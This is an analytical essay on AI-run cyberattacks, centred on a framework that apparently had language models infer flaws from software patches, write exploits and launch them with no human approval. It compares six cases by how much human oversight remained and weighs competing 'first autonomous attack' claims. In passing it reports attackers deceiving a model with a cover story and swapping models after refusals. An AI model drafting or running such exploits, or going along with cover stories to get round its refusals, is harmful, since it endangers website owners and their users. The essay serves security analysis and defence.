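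The framework could use several frontier models (the most capable ones that AI companies offer) and others that ran locally, on computers outside those companies' control. The operators may have connected so many so that the framework could give routine reading to a cheap model and hard problems to a better one. They may also have wanted it to be able to switch models if one refused a request or a company closed the account, which can't happen with a local model because it doesn't depend on a company account.

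The same server held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for tasks that attackers have automated for years. Some scripts explored a victim's internal network, some guessed passwords by trying one after another, and some installed webshells. Another removed webshells left by rival attackers, which keeps the website to one intruder and lowers the chance that a rival's clumsiness will alert the site's owner. Whoever wrote that script evidently expected to meet other intruders, as is common with n-days, because anyone who studies a patch can learn about the same flaw.

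### From a patch to a running exploit

exploit_agent watched popular web applications, programs that people use through a browser. Google described the order of its work only briefly, so the table fills in what any system of this kind needs at each stage.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for patches | A list of web applications | The code before and after a patch |
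| Comparing the code | Both versions | The lines that changed |
| Inferring the flaw | The changed lines, and anything published about them | A theory of what the patch repairs |
| Drafting an exploit | The theory and the old code | A program meant to use the flaw |
| Running the exploit | The program and the addresses of websites | Access to a website, or a failed attempt |

Suppose a company makes an event-booking plugin, an add-on for websites, and releases a new version with 400 changed lines of code. Most of them alter colours and translations. Three add a check so that only staff can download guest lists. The system detects the release, lists the 400 lines, picks out the three and infers that the old version probably let strangers download guest lists. It then writes a program that tries to download them and runs it against websites that use the plugin.

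Ordinary software can watch for new releases and list the differences between two files without AI. But if a company runs a program only on its own servers, it can fix the program there without giving anyone the code, which leaves attackers with nothing to compare. ThreatRoundup's *TeamCity Agent Takeover Bug Exploited a Day After the Patch* (2026) describes a serious flaw in TeamCity, a program that helps developers build and test software. Its maker, JetBrains, fixed the version it hosts for customers, but customers who ran TeamCity on their own machines were still at risk until they installed an update.

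Inferring the flaw from the patch takes judgement that used to require a skilled person. The model has to find the three lines that matter among 400 and work backwards from the repair to the flaw. It may mistake harmless tidying-up for a security fix, or find the right lines but miss that only a logged-in user can reach them.

Google published one excerpt of exploit_agent's work from about this point in the cycle. It shows the framework examining the access controls, or rules about who may do what, in Spectra, a plugin for the website software WordPress. Faisal (2026) gives the version as 2.19.25 in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*. A plugin's access rules are usually fairly simple, which is where models perform best, according to Google's account in May.

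The excerpt is evidence that the system analysed real software. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, points out that the excerpt does not prove Spectra had an exploitable flaw.

A correct theory can still lead to an exploit that doesn't work. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two vulnerabilities. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most did not work and AI had probably written them. They show that a model can easily produce something that looks like an exploit but isn't one. They are a poor guide to exploit_agent's failure rate, though, because anyone can publish a program and call it an exploit, and some people do it for attention.

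After two flaws in PaperCut's print management software were disclosed in late August, researchers also succeeded in using language models to produce working exploits within a day, Riley reports. These researchers were professionals, including the security company Huntress Labs, and presumably discarded whatever failed. Their results make it plausible that a model could write an exploit from a recent disclosure, but exploit_agent had to do so without anyone to discard the failures.

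A working exploit can still fail on websites whose owners have installed the patch, have a firewall that blocks the request, or use settings that prevent attackers from reaching the flaw. Settings of this kind had stopped the agent that Unit 42 traced to a hacker in Zhuhai. An exploit may also need information that the attacker lacks. To use the TeamCity flaw, attackers had to know the identifier of a machine already connected to the victim's server, and they tried to guess it. ThreatRoundup reports that they attacked decoys belonging to the security company watchTowr on 3 December, one day after JetBrains disclosed the flaw. By 4 December, nobody had reported a successful break-in at a real organisation.

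The agents of GTG-10007, the group in Changsha, tested each exploit on a private copy of the software before using it on a victim, as a careful developer would. Google's description of exploit_agent, as Riley and Markovic report it, goes straight from drafting an exploit to running it. If the system had no test in between, it first tried every exploit on somebody's website. This would waste many attempts and leave traces of all of them, which fits Google's remark that frameworks of this kind "trade stealth for velocity".

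Operators who don't mind being noticed can tolerate a high failure rate. Suppose inferring the flaw, drafting the exploit and running it each succeed half the time. Then one patch in eight leads to a break-in somewhere, and a system that processes 40 patches a week averages five break-ins. These figures are invented, but they show why such a system can be worth running even if it usually fails. Few people would keep doing work that failed seven times in eight, but the software's operators pay only for computing.

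exploit_agent's cycle is short and starts afresh with each patch, so a mistake on one patch doesn't carry over to the next. The cycle also avoids the long sequences of steps that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found difficult for AI systems. This makes the task easier than that of JADEPUFFER's agent, which had to keep one intrusion going from the break-in to the ransom note.

### Why patched flaws suit this design

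Bayard quotes John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, as saying that it is far easier to work backwards from a patch than to look for a zero-day. One reason is that a security patch almost always means the old version had a flaw, while a search for a zero-day may find nothing.

The patch also greatly reduces how much code the model has to read. At roughly ten tokens a line, a program of 200,000 lines comes to about two million tokens, and 400 changed lines come to 4,000. The actual reduction is smaller, because the model has to read some of the surrounding code to understand the change, but it is still large, and attackers who use a commercial model pay by the token. Faisal adds that a patched flaw often comes with release notes and public research, which a model can use to learn what kind of mistake to look for before it reads any code.

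With two versions of a program, an attacker can also check an exploit automatically. An exploit for the repaired flaw should work on the old version and fail on the new one. If it fails on both, the model has made a mistake. If it works on both, either the patch is incomplete or the exploit uses some other flaw. Software can run this comparison without a person to interpret the result. Someone hunting for a zero-day can't use this check because there is no repaired version. The descriptions of exploit_agent don't indicate that it ran the comparison, but its operators, or others who copy the design, could add it fairly easily.

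The attacker depends on people being slow to update, but many usually are. Four days after the PaperCut disclosure, a campaign still hit hundreds of organisations, according to Riley. Popular web applications are good targets because they run on many small websites, where often nobody is responsible for installing updates. The attacker needs to write only one exploit for each flaw and can then use it on every unpatched website, so the cost of the AI depends mainly on the number of patches and hardly at all on the number of victims.

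This method works best for attackers who don't mind whom they attack. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to wait for a flaw in software the ministry uses, then hope the ministry is slow to update. An attacker willing to target any website with a certain plugin can start with whichever patch appears next. Hultquist told Matthews that most attackers were still pursuing "known, unfixed issues", only with much greater speed and scale. On that view, exploit_agent automated an ordinary kind of attack, and automation was possible partly for that reason.

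### Russian comments and French websites

Google did not name a group or a state. Otto reports that Google based its description of the operators as Russian-speaking on comments in the code, including the instruction for the user to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat".

The comment is odd because a person writing a configuration file for their own use would hardly need it. A developer may have written the file for colleagues and wanted to stop them from posting keys in a group chat. Or an AI coding assistant may have written it and warned its user not to paste secret keys into their conversation, in which case the comment would be in the language the user wrote in. Either explanation points to a Russian speaker, though in the second the operator may have done little of the programming.

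Language is weak evidence of where someone is or whom they work for. Many people outside Russia speak Russian, and anyone can copy a file with Russian comments or add them to mislead investigators. Bayard mentions Russia as a possible origin but adds that Google did not attribute the operation to anyone. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* says Russian-speaking hackers developed the tool. They may have, but comments in a configuration file are better evidence of who set up the software than of who wrote it.

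Markovic and Riley write that "victim telemetry", meaning automatically recorded data about the attackers' targets, suggests that the operator was most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto refers instead to victim data on the staging server. The difference affects how strongly the evidence supports the finding, because files on the server would show what the attackers had collected or planned there, whereas telemetry from other sources might cover activity that never passed through it.

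According to Lazzaroni, Google did not name the French organisations or confirm that the attackers had compromised all of them. The choice of sectors reveals little about the motive. Such websites have many visitors and store many passwords, which makes them useful to ordinary criminals, but a government that wanted to influence French opinion might be interested in some of the same sites.

The French focus is also slightly surprising. The system was built around popular web applications whose plugins are used all over the world, so attacking every unpatched website it could find would hit many countries. The operator may have limited exploit_agent to French addresses, or the French victims may have come from other work on the same server, such as password guessing, that didn't involve exploit_agent.

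### The stretch that Google's claim covers

Google wrote that during the past quarter it had identified, "for the first time", attackers using tools based on language models to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop".

exploit_agent worked out on its own what flaw each patch repaired. Calling this "discovery" is generous, because someone must already have found the flaw for the software's maker to fix it. It is still an accomplishment, since the notes that accompany a patch may contain little information about the underlying mistake, but it is easier than what the criminals with the zero-day in Google's May report had to do. "Exploitation" means using an exploit against a target, and an attacker can automate it even if most attempts fail.

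Google says the operation was fully autonomous from the release of a patch to the running of an exploit. Politico, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, noted that earlier models often needed skilled hackers "to guide them or fix mistakes". Google's claim does not cover the preparations, such as choosing the models and entering the keys, or anything the attackers did after getting in.

Google was in a good position to judge that because it had the framework itself, whereas Sysdig had to infer from the timing of commands whether a person was directing JADEPUFFER's agent. An investigator can search the framework's files for a point where the software stops and waits for approval, and Google's conclusion implies that it found none. That conclusion would hold even if someone was watching the system run.

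According to a sentence that Bayard translates from Google Threat Intelligence Group's report, the tool develops exploits and also runs them without human intervention. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's four authors, told Information Age the same. Some of Google's shorter statements don't mention that the tool runs the exploits, so a reader might think that people launched them. In one quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the agents compare code, identify vulnerabilities and "automatically develop exploits". A Google post on X, which Bayard reproduces, also ends with the building of attacks.

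Several journalists went further than Google, which did not claim that the steps after the break-in happened without a person. Otto begins by calling the operation the first cyberattack run "end-to-end" by AI, with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", but later quotes Google's narrower sentence. Faisal also writes that no person was involved "at any step". Lazzaroni was more careful, describing a system that works with limited human intervention and concluding that fully autonomous cyberattacks were not yet a reality.

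Google bears some responsibility for the broader versions. Matthews quotes a statement Google released with the report: "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." The slogan doesn't specify which part of an attack is autonomous, so a reader who saw only that sentence would reasonably assume the whole attack is.

The words "for the first time" are ambiguous too. They could mean that no attacker had done this before, or only that Google had not seen one do it. Bayard translates the sentence in the second sense, attaching the phrase to what GTIG had identified. This reading is safer, because a company can vouch only for its own observations. The finding is still important on this reading, since few companies see as many attacks as Google does.

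### Details that Google did not disclose

Google did not publish the number of successful attacks, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the operators had built an effective system or one that mostly produced failed requests. Both would fit the description of a system that automates discovery and exploitation. Even a rough success rate, such as the number of working exploits per hundred patches, would make the finding much easier to interpret.

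The stolen data would be better evidence of success if Google had connected it to particular exploits. Investigators could in principle make that connection by comparing times. If the framework ran an exploit against a school's website at 3:10 and files from that school reached the server at 3:14, the exploit probably let the attackers in. Matthews, Markovic and Riley all mention the stolen data alongside the attackers' other tools, but none of them reports such a link. The "pilot" label is another reason for caution, because the operators may have collected much of the data before they had exploit_agent.

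The time exploit_agent took to turn a patch into an attack is also unknown. Faisal writes that Google's researchers advise owners of internet-facing systems to install patches within about 24 hours, but no other account of the report repeats this figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it is advice to defenders, and exploit_agent could have been much faster or slower.

The models have not been identified either. Markovic, Otto and Riley mention several frontier and local models without naming any. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks the misuse of both Gemini and other companies' products, so Google's publication of the case is little evidence of whose models the attackers used. The names would help explain how the operators got their requests answered. GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude with a cover story, and many users of ARTEX chose DeepSeek models that hardly objected. exploit_agent's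 operators may have needed neither approach to have a model compare two versions of a program, which honest developers ask models to do every day. Drafting an exploit and running it against a stranger's website is much harder to pass off as routine, and they may have left that to the local models.

It is also unclear whether an agent or a person ran the scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells. An agent could have started them as soon as an exploit succeeded, which would extend the autonomous part of the attack well into the victim's network. But a person could equally have read a list of compromised websites and run the scripts by hand. The scripts are ordinary tools that work the same way in both cases, and finding them on the same server as exploit_agent doesn't show that the framework ever used them.

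## How much human work remained in each case

Google described exploit_agent's work up to the break-in but said little about what came after. Accounts of the other attacks have gaps in different places, so the table compares six cases step by step, in the order Anthropic, Google and Sysdig reported them.

"Person" means people did the step, perhaps with advice from a model. "AI with approval" means AI did much of the work, but a person directed it or had to approve it first. "AI alone" means nobody directed or approved anything during the step. "Not reported" means the published evidence doesn't show which of these labels applies.

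| Case | Building the tools | Choosing the goal and targets | Finding a vulnerability | Writing an exploit | Getting in | Moving through the network | Taking or destroying data | Profiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Person | Person | AI with approval | Not reported | AI with approval | AI with approval | AI with approval | AI with approval |
| GTG-1002 | Person | Person | AI alone | AI alone | AI with approval | AI with approval | AI with approval | Not reported |
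| May zero-day | Not reported | Person | AI with approval | AI with approval | Person | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| JADEPUFFER | Person | Person | Not reported | Not reported | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone |
| Six-hour credential theft | Person | Person | AI alone | Not reported | AI alone | Not reported | AI alone | Not reported |
| exploit_agent | Person | Person | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

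Some of these entries were hard to decide. The columns on finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit cover how the attackers first got in. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that the criminal in the GTG-2002 case began with compromised VPNs, the private connections staff use to reach an office network from outside. Getting in that way may not have required an exploit. The GTG-1002 entries follow Anthropic's full report, but if Jacob Klein was right that a person reviewed Claude's list before any testing, "AI with approval" would be the better entry under finding a vulnerability.

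The May entries under "finding" and "writing" are based on Google's claim that a model supported both tasks, because nobody has shown that the model worked alone. The entry "person" under "getting in" describes what the criminals planned, because Google may have stopped them before they carried it out.

Clark did not report whether JADEPUFFER's operator or the agent picked the flaw in Langflow, but the agent chose its own methods against the second server. Under profiting, the agent only wrote a ransom note, and the operator would presumably have had to read the replies and collect the money. The credential theft row covers only theft from the agents' victims, but SiliconANGLE reported that a person had first broken into the cloud account from which the agents worked.

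### Which steps passed to AI

In GTG-2002, the earliest case, AI already did much of the work in five of the eight columns, and no later case has more. Later attackers gave AI few new kinds of work, but they supervised and approved much less of it. AI did no steps alone in GTG-2002, two in GTG-1002, none in the May case, four in JADEPUFFER, and three in each of the last two cases.

Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit were the first steps to run without human approval, in the GTG-1002 case. An attacker risks little by automating them, because a wrong theory about a flaw wastes some computing time and writing an exploit does not alert the victim. Using the exploit might alert the victim, which is a good reason for spies to require human approval at that point, as GTG-1002's operators did.

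In the 2026 cases, AI agents broke in without a human approving that step. The credential thief and exploit_agent's operators were attacking in bulk, so they could tolerate most attempts failing. That doesn't explain JADEPUFFER, whose operator had picked a particular victim and still left everything from the break-in onwards to the agent. The operator may have been confident, careless or unable to do the work themselves.

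It is less clear that AI has taken over the later steps. JADEPUFFER is the only case marked "AI alone" for moving through the network, and even there a person had probably supplied the password for the most valuable machine. It is least clear for profiting, because a ransom note is only the beginning of extortion. Claude had already written such notes for the criminal in the GTG-2002 case a year earlier.

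The decline in human work was also uneven. In the May case, AI helped find a flaw unknown to the software's maker, a harder task than anything GTG-1002 is known to have accomplished. But the criminals kept the job of launching the attack, while GTG-1002's operators let Claude carry out the break-in once they had approved it. Neither operation was more autonomous in every respect. Of the six cases, exploit_agent is the most recent, but JADEPUFFER's agent worked alone over more of the known steps.

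People chose the goal in all six cases, and they built the tools in every case where the builder has been reported. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in May that using AI for reconnaissance and troubleshooting let attackers "focus their human capital on the higher-order strategic elements of campaigns". The table fits that description, although people may have spent very little time on strategy in the later cases.

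Choosing targets had become less work. GTG-1002's operators named each organisation, while exploit_agent's operators only had to choose a type of software and perhaps a country. The matching sites that had not installed a patch then became the targets. The operators still set that rule, but they only had to set it once, and they may never have heard of most of the websites it covered. The hacker in Zhuhai let an agent choose targets more freely, but it broke into nothing.

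People may also be starting to do less of the building. ITPro's account of the credential theft does not rule out that the chatbot wrote much of the framework. If it did, "AI with approval" would be a fairer entry for that cell. Somebody also has to pay for the models and servers. Clark notes that an agent running on stolen access to AI services costs its operator close to nothing, since the bill goes to the account's owner. Even then, a person has to steal or buy the access before the first agent can start.

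### Gaps in the table

Fourteen of the table's 48 cells are marked "not reported", nine of them in the last three columns. Investigators often know how an attacker got in but not what the attacker did with the access, so the table probably understates the work that people or agents did after the break-in.

The type of evidence also changed around the time the approvals disappeared. Anthropic had its own records of GTG-2002 and GTG-1002. For the four cases from 2026, the published accounts rely mainly on code, commands and files, in which an approval may leave no trace. Investigators could therefore have missed some of the human involvement in those cases, making the fall look larger than it was.

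This is a smaller problem for exploit_agent because Google had the framework itself. JADEPUFFER's 31-second repair left barely enough time for someone to approve the new code without reading it. Google's account is the only evidence outsiders have that the agents in the credential theft fixed errors and changed addresses without an operator.

The table also treats long and short stretches of work alike. In GTG-1002, hours of unattended data collection count as "AI with approval" because of one decision at the end. A single number might capture these differences better.

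### Counting actions

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002 is the best-known figure for an AI's share of an intrusion. The simplest way to calculate such a share is to count actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions against a company and a person gives five approvals, the person accounts for 5 of 1,005 actions, or about 0.5%. But if the agent can't break in, use a stolen password or copy a file until the person agrees, the person still controls the whole intrusion.

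The human share can also fall when the person's role hasn't changed. A clumsy agent might need 10,000 actions to do the same job because it repeats scans and mistypes commands. Those extra actions would lower the human share to 0.05% and make the attack look ten times more autonomous.

The share of actions an AI performed can help estimate how much labour the attacker saved, if those actions resemble work a person would otherwise have done, but it is almost useless for determining who was in control.

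### Counting decision points

The number of human decision points is a direct measure of human control. Anthropic estimated that GTG-1002 had four to six for each target. exploit_agent had none between the release of a patch and the attempt to break in. That difference matters far more than whether AI performed 99.5% or 100% of the actions.

It is hard to decide what to count as a human decision. One group might approve an attack on a whole network once, while another approves an attack on each of its 20 machines separately. The second group makes 20 times as many decisions but perhaps has no more real control, especially if its members approve everything. Decisions made in advance are also easy to miss. If exploit_agent's operator limited it to French addresses, that setting restricted every later attack, but someone counting only the decisions made while the system was running would find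 none.

*Cybersecurity AI*, by the roboticist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, argues that a person with a veto is part of the system's decision-making, even if they review the work later. One example is XBOW, a commercial AI penetration tester that topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for reports of vulnerabilities. Its makers advertised that it needed no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. A criminal who copied XBOW's design would not have to follow that policy and could drop the review without improving the AI, but would have to put up with more false findings.

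### Human time per victim

Attackers care about how much of their own time each victim costs them. A simple formula gives the average:

human time per victim = F/N + v

F is the time people spend setting up the system, N is the number of victims, and v is the attention people must give each victim. As N grows, the set-up time per victim falls, but v stays the same.

Two hypothetical groups each spend 40 hours on set-up. The first attacks 30 organisations and spends another half hour on each, so its human work averages 40/30 + 0.5, or about 1.8 hours per victim. The second attacks 1,000 organisations and does no further work, so its average is 40/1,000 of an hour, or 2.4 minutes.

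Those groups differ in both how many organisations they attack and how much attention they give each one. If the half-hour group also attacked 1,000 organisations, it would spend 32.4 minutes on each, including 30 minutes of attention. In total it would need 540 hours, more than 13 working weeks for one person, while the group that gave no attention would still need only 40 hours.

Half an hour of operator time per victim is plausible for GTG-1002. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the operator's time adds up to 7 to 30 minutes for a victim that went through both steps, excluding any time spent on the survey or on stolen passwords.

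Suppose the half hour consists of five approvals of six minutes each. Once the system is built, one operator working 40 hours a week can handle 80 victims a week, or 400 if the group drops four of the approvals. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per victim, the last approval is only about 0.1% of the activity, but dropping it means the operator's time no longer limits the number of victims. The group is then limited by its computing budget and the number of vulnerable systems it can reach.

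The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that full automation would remove the "bottleneck of human involvement" and could let attackers work at much greater scale. Most of this gain may come only when the last human steps are automated, because an attacker who automates 99% of the work but keeps one human approval per victim still needs more staff or hours as the number of victims grows.

Agents also have to wait for approvals. GTG-1002's operators kept office hours, so an agent that needed a decision just after they left on a Friday would have waited about 63 hours for six minutes of human work. Human time per victim does not include that delay, so it understates how much an approval slows the attack.

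When attacks fail, the last human approval takes even more operator time per success. If GTG-1002's operators had spent the hypothetical 40 hours on set-up and half an hour on each of 30 targets, they would have used 55 hours, or nearly 14 for each of the four reported successes. The actual time would be lower, because some attacks fail before there is much to review. Without approvals, a failed attempt takes none of the operator's time.

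None of the six cases has all three inputs the formula needs. The credential theft comes closest. If the "thousands" of stolen credentials were at least 2,000, the attacker spent an average of less than 11 seconds on each, even if they worked for the whole six hours. That figure leaves out any earlier time spent on the playbooks or the first break-in. The time per victim could also be higher, since one victim may have lost hundreds of credentials.

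For exploit_agent, v has been reported as zero only up to the break-in. If the operators then searched each compromised website by hand for half an hour, 1,000 victims would still take them 540 hours. They could avoid this work by selling the access in bulk or by having software copy the same kinds of file from every site. Set-up work can also recur, because AI companies close accounts and somebody has to replace the access keys.

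### Published scales of autonomy

Several published scales assign a level or category to an automated system. They were not designed to compare these six cases, and they give conflicting results for some of them.

The scale in *Cybersecurity AI* is one of the few made specifically for hacking tools. It has six levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars:

- At Level 0, a person works without any tools.
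- At Level 1, tools carry out a person's commands.
- At Level 2, a model suggests plans and writes code, but a person carries them out.
- At Level 3, AI can complete an attack sequence in a well-defined situation, with people handling unusual cases and checking results.
- At Level 4, AI handles a whole security assessment with minimal help.
- At Level 5, AI does everything in all conditions, which no system could do when the paper appeared in June 2025.

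The May case fits Level 2, because the criminals apparently meant to run the model's code themselves. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 fit Level 3, the highest level the paper allows for a system that requires human clicks. The other three cases are harder to place because their agents needed no clicks, but Level 4 also requires a system to suggest repairs for the flaws it finds. Criminals, unlike penetration testers, have no reason to do this, so on a literal reading all three stay at Level 3. Without that requirement, JADEPUFFER is the strongest candidate for Level 4, since its agent handled everything from the break-in to the ransom note. exploit_agent still seems to fit Level 3, because it repeats a short, well-defined cycle.

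Level numbers are not comparable across scales. *A Survey on Agentic Security* rated 39 of 47 offensive research systems at its own Level 3 and found that offensive systems largely operated without human approval, while most defensive systems ranked lower. The survey appeared in October 2025, a month before Anthropic described GTG-1002, so researchers were already building attack agents that largely ran without human approval when GTG-1002's operators were still approving Claude's main steps. This supports the view of Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design decision. The operators probably had more to lose from a mistake than a researcher running a test.

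*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles to rate the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves. On that scale, GTG-2002's criminal was probably a collaborator (Level 2), because the criminal and Claude both planned and carried out the work. GTG-1002's operators were approvers (Level 4). The May criminals could have been anything from operators to consultants. In the other three cases, the user was at most an observer (Level 5) during the part that ran unattended. The scale therefore can't distinguish exploit_agent's short cycle from JADEPUFFER's much longer intrusion, since both fall under Level 5.

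*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures and misuse of AI agents, would separate them, but in the opposite order from *Cybersecurity AI*. It uses four categories: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Its example of a semi-autonomous system is a coding agent that issued several consequential commands without approval while doing a task its user had assigned. Its example of a fully autonomous system is a bot that ran continuously, monitored incoming text and published replies without anyone checking them.

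By those examples, JADEPUFFER and the credential theft would probably be semi-autonomous, because an attacker gave the agents a particular job. exploit_agent would be fully autonomous, because it kept watching for patches and acting on them. GTG-1002 would be an approval-gated copilot. GTG-2002's category would depend on whether the criminal had turned off Claude Code's confirmation prompts, and the May case might count only as an assistant. The registry classifies a system by the authority it exercised in the incident. This makes sense for attack frameworks too, since their developers may advertise more autonomy than attackers use.

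*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as one that selects its own targets from a set and chooses its actions against them without a person approving each engagement, within limits authorised by a state. GTG-1002 probably had a state behind it, but people named its targets and approved the attacks. JADEPUFFER's agent needed no approval, but a person had chosen the victim. exploit_agent comes closer than either, because it could attack any website in a large group as soon as a patch revealed a vulnerability. It would still fall outside the definition unless a state had authorised it, and Google has not attributed the operation to a state.

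## Whether Google's case was the first fully autonomous attack

Between November 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, Sysdig and Google each announced a first in AI-run attacks, and Google did so twice. The announcements describe different kinds of operation and different parts of an attack, so they compete less than they seem to.

| Announcement | Claimed first | Longest stretch reported without a person's approval |
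|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Espionage campaign orchestrated by AI | A single phase, such as surveying one network |
| Google, May 2026 | Zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI | None |
| Sysdig, July 2026 | Ransomware attack run by an AI agent | Break-in to ransom note |
| Google, November 2026 | Discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities with no person in the loop | Release of a patch to attempted break-in |

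All four claims can be true. GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps, so Anthropic's claim is compatible with JADEPUFFER being the first ransomware attack without such approvals. Sysdig did not claim that JADEPUFFER's agent had found a new vulnerability, so its claim is compatible with Google's claim about exploit_agent. The claims conflict only when someone shortens one to "the first fully autonomous attack" without saying which part of the attack was autonomous.

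Google also limited its claims to its own observations. In May, it wrote of "the first time we've identified" an attacker using such a zero-day exploit. In November, Kelli Vanderlee of GTIG told Information Age that exploit_agent was "the first example that we identified" of attackers using language models to find a vulnerability, write the exploit and use it to gain access. Both statements support the cautious reading of "for the first time" in the November report, under which an earlier case seen by someone else would not make the claim false.

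### The case for Google's claim

In the earlier cases, agents either broke in through known routes or needed permission to use a new one. JADEPUFFER's agent entered through a Langflow flaw that attackers had been using for more than a year. Claude wrote exploits for the group GTG-1002, but an operator had to approve their use. exploit_agent, however, wrote its own exploits and ran them without asking for approval.

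exploit_agent also needed nobody to start each attack. GTG-1002's operators entered a target, as ARTEX's users do. exploit_agent compared versions of popular web applications continuously, Riley reports, so a new attack began when a software maker released a patch. If its operator had gone on holiday for a fortnight, the system could have attacked flaws that were still secret when the operator left. GTG-1002's campaign would have stopped at the next approval. JADEPUFFER's agent would have finished with its one victim, and in early July Michael Clark told CyberScoop that Sysdig had not seen the operation attack anyone else.

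But "continuously" describes what the software was designed to do. Google has not reported how long exploit_agent ran or how many patches it processed, and the people operating it called it a pilot. If they ran it on only two patches over a weekend, for example, it would still have automated the whole sequence, but it would have been closer to an experiment than to an attacker that runs continuously.

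### JADEPUFFER went further into the network

In late June 2026, more than four months before Google's announcement, JADEPUFFER's agent explored a network, moved to a second server, encrypted data and left a ransom note. Google does not claim that exploit_agent did any of these things. If a "fully autonomous attack" is one that runs from the break-in to the damage, Sysdig's JADEPUFFER case takes priority over Google's.

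Sysdig also documented a specific attack. Roey Eliyahu, head of Salt Security, said that after two years of theory researchers had "a real case with a timeline" (McCann, 2026, *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*). Google has published no comparable account of a single attack by exploit_agent, so outsiders know more about what the system was built to do than about its effects on any victim.

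McCann nevertheless concludes that fully autonomous ransomware "remains out of reach for now", because a person chose JADEPUFFER's victim, provided the servers and supplied credentials. exploit_agent would also fail this reasonable standard, because its operators set up a server, entered the access keys and decided what kind of software to attack. The main difference is that somebody apparently gave JADEPUFFER's agent the password to its most valuable target. Google has not reported that exploit_agent received similar help.

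Accounts also differ on who broke into the first server. McCann writes that the attackers exploited the Langflow flaw and that the agent's work started "once inside". CyberScoop's list of what the agent handled starts with reconnaissance and omits the break-in, whereas Sysdig's own report attributes the attack to the agent from the Langflow server onwards. If a person did break in, exploit_agent's unattended work ended roughly where JADEPUFFER's began. Even in that case, JADEPUFFER's agent used at least one exploit without approval, because it later used a flaw from 2021 against the second server.

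### Earlier cases that come closer

Anthropic's September report challenges Google's claim more directly. GTG-50020's unsupervised agents looked for vulnerabilities in companies' web applications and tried to exploit them, which are the two activities in Google's sentence. Anthropic had disrupted the operations in its report by August, so this one probably came before Google's discovery. News outlets were already calling such operations autonomous, as in The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026).

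The two cases may still differ, because GTG-50020 seems to have directed the agents at particular companies, and the agents may have used standard attacks against websites without writing new exploit code. Vanderlee counts writing such code as part of what made Google's case a first. Neither Anthropic nor Google has said how often the agents got in, so the cases can't be compared on success rate. GTG-50020 is the best reason to doubt Google's claim if Google meant that no attacker had automated discovery and exploitation before.

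The PaperCut campaign, which hit hundreds of organisations, is another possibility. GreyNoise Intelligence, which monitors internet attacks, tracked the campaign. Riley writes that the attackers are believed to have built their exploits with language models. But a person presumably chose PaperCut's software as the target, and neither Riley nor Information Age reports whether a person approved the exploits before the attackers used them.

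### Where "end-to-end" starts and stops

Otto describes exploit_agent as running an attack "end-to-end", but at least two people had already used that expression for earlier attacks. Jacob Klein of Anthropic used it in August 2025, more than a year before Google's report, for the extortion of at least 17 organisations with Claude Code. Clark told CyberScoop that JADEPUFFER was "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making". The expression doesn't establish that an attack was fully autonomous, because a person gave Claude instructions throughout the extortion operation.

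Clark evidently meant that the agent chose the actions once the operation had started. Otto makes the strongest claim, that no person was involved even after the break-in. Google's own sentence does not cover that period.

Several headlines were more exact. Markovic's headline describes an agent "writing and launching exploits", which closely fits the stretch Google described. Riley's mentions only turning patches into exploits, which is slightly too narrow because exploit_agent also ran them. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, emphasises that the attacks were real. Google says the attackers used the system on real targets, although it has not linked the stolen data to particular exploits. Information Age's headline goes too far with "No human input", since the configuration file included instructions for a user on where to enter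 the keys.

Google's broadest statement is the title of a company post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). In the post's description, attackers are only "shifting to autonomous attacks". The description also promotes Google AI Threat Defense, which uses Gemini to defend against them. Google therefore has a commercial reason to make the threat sound large, as Anthropic had a reason to advertise what Claude could do. This is a reason to prefer Google's narrower statement to the title, but it is not evidence that the narrower statement is wrong.

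### Worms and exploit kits

Computer programs carried out attacks without anyone directing each step long before language models existed. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It reached thousands of machines by guessing passwords and using flaws in common software.

Later worms resemble the 2026 cases even more closely. In January 2003, the Slammer worm carried out an n-day attack without human direction, infecting about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm broke into more than 200,000 computers, encrypted their files and displayed ransom demands. It also used a flaw for which a patch already existed. Like JADEPUFFER nine years later, WannaCry automated the attack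 from break-in to ransom note.

Criminals have also long used exploit kits, programs that check a website visitor's browser for outdated software and pick a suitable exploit from a collection. So even the automatic choice of an exploit isn't new. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, partly supports this objection. He told Matthews that most attackers "aren't using new groundbreaking methods".

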